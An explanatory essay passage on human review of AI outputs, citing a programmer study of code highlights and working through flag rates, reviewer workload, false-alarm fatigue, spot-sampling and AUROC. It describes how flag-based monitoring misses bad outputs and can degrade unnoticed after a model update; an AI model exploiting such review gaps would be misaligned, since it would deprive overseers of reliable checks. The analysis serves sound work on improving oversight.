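If most marks turn out to be false alarms, reviewers have good reason to stop paying attention to them. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested two kinds of highlight on 30 programmers, who had up to ten minutes to correct each of three pieces of AI-written code. One kind marked tokens to which the model had given a low probability. The other marked tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when correcting the same code. Both highlighted about the same amount of text:

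| Highlights | Average time | Tests passed | Highlighted tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 minutes | 38.3% | – |
| Low probability | 9.58 minutes | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| Likely to need editing | 8.61 minutes | 50.0% | 64.7% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance in a study this small. Low-probability highlights often fell on correct code, such as "if" and "return", because a model can spread probability across several good continuations. Programmers did not change most of those tokens and gained nothing from the highlights.

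The edit-based highlights were unrealistically good, because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. Even so, they could lead someone to stop too early. In one task, the only highlighted character was an unnecessary zero. Deleting it made the program pass every test but left an error in a case the tests didn't cover.

Each session lasted about an hour, so this experiment can't show how attention changes over months of false alarms. But a mark can lose its value if false alarms lead people to pay less attention to it, even if its accuracy never changes.

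### A reviewer's workload

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 1% of them bad, and its reports flag 90% of the bad outputs and 5% of the good ones. The reports then flag 585 outputs, 90 bad and 495 good, and miss 10 bad ones. Reviewers who read only the flagged outputs have 94% fewer to read, and about 15% of those are bad, compared with 1% of all outputs.

How many bad outputs they catch also depends on how often they recognise one:

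| What reviewers read | Outputs read | Caught if they recognise every bad output | Caught if they recognise 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 100 | 70 |
| Flagged outputs only | 585 | 90 | 63 |
| A random 585 | 585 | About 6 | About 4 |

If 90 of 100 bad outputs are flagged, reviewers who check only flagged outputs will miss the other 10. They can still catch more bad outputs overall if the lighter workload lets them read more carefully. If they recognise 80% of the bad outputs they read instead of 70%, they catch 72, compared with 70 from reading everything.

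Reviewers who trust the reports too much may approve all 9,415 unflagged outputs, so they catch none of the bad ones even if they spend time reading them. Reviewers tired of 495 false alarms may dismiss real problems. If they approve a third of the 90 flagged bad outputs, they catch only 60, even if they would have recognised all 90 by reading carefully.

When reviewers stop checking unflagged outputs, they also can't tell when the reports get worse. Suppose the reports flag 90 of 100 bad outputs, but after a model update they flag only 50 of 100. Reviewers now find fewer bad outputs, so the model appears to have improved.

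Reviewers can check for bad outputs that weren't flagged by reading a random sample of the unflagged ones. If 50 bad outputs have slipped through, a sample of 500 has about a 93% chance of including at least one. If only 10 have, the chance is about 42%, so reviewers who find none can't conclude that none slipped through. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 10, they would have to read about 2,400 outputs.

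The flags in this example are also better than most confidence signals. They catch 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flag 5% of good ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.925. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results and found that signals for separating right from wrong factual answers usually score between 0.70 and 0.85.

Even 0.85 makes a large difference to the workload. If the scores of good and bad outputs follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90 of the 100 bad outputs means also flagging about 43% of the good ones, so reviewers would read about 4,300 outputs. If the company instead flags only 5% of the good outputs, reviewers would read about 540 but find only 43 of the 100 bad ones.
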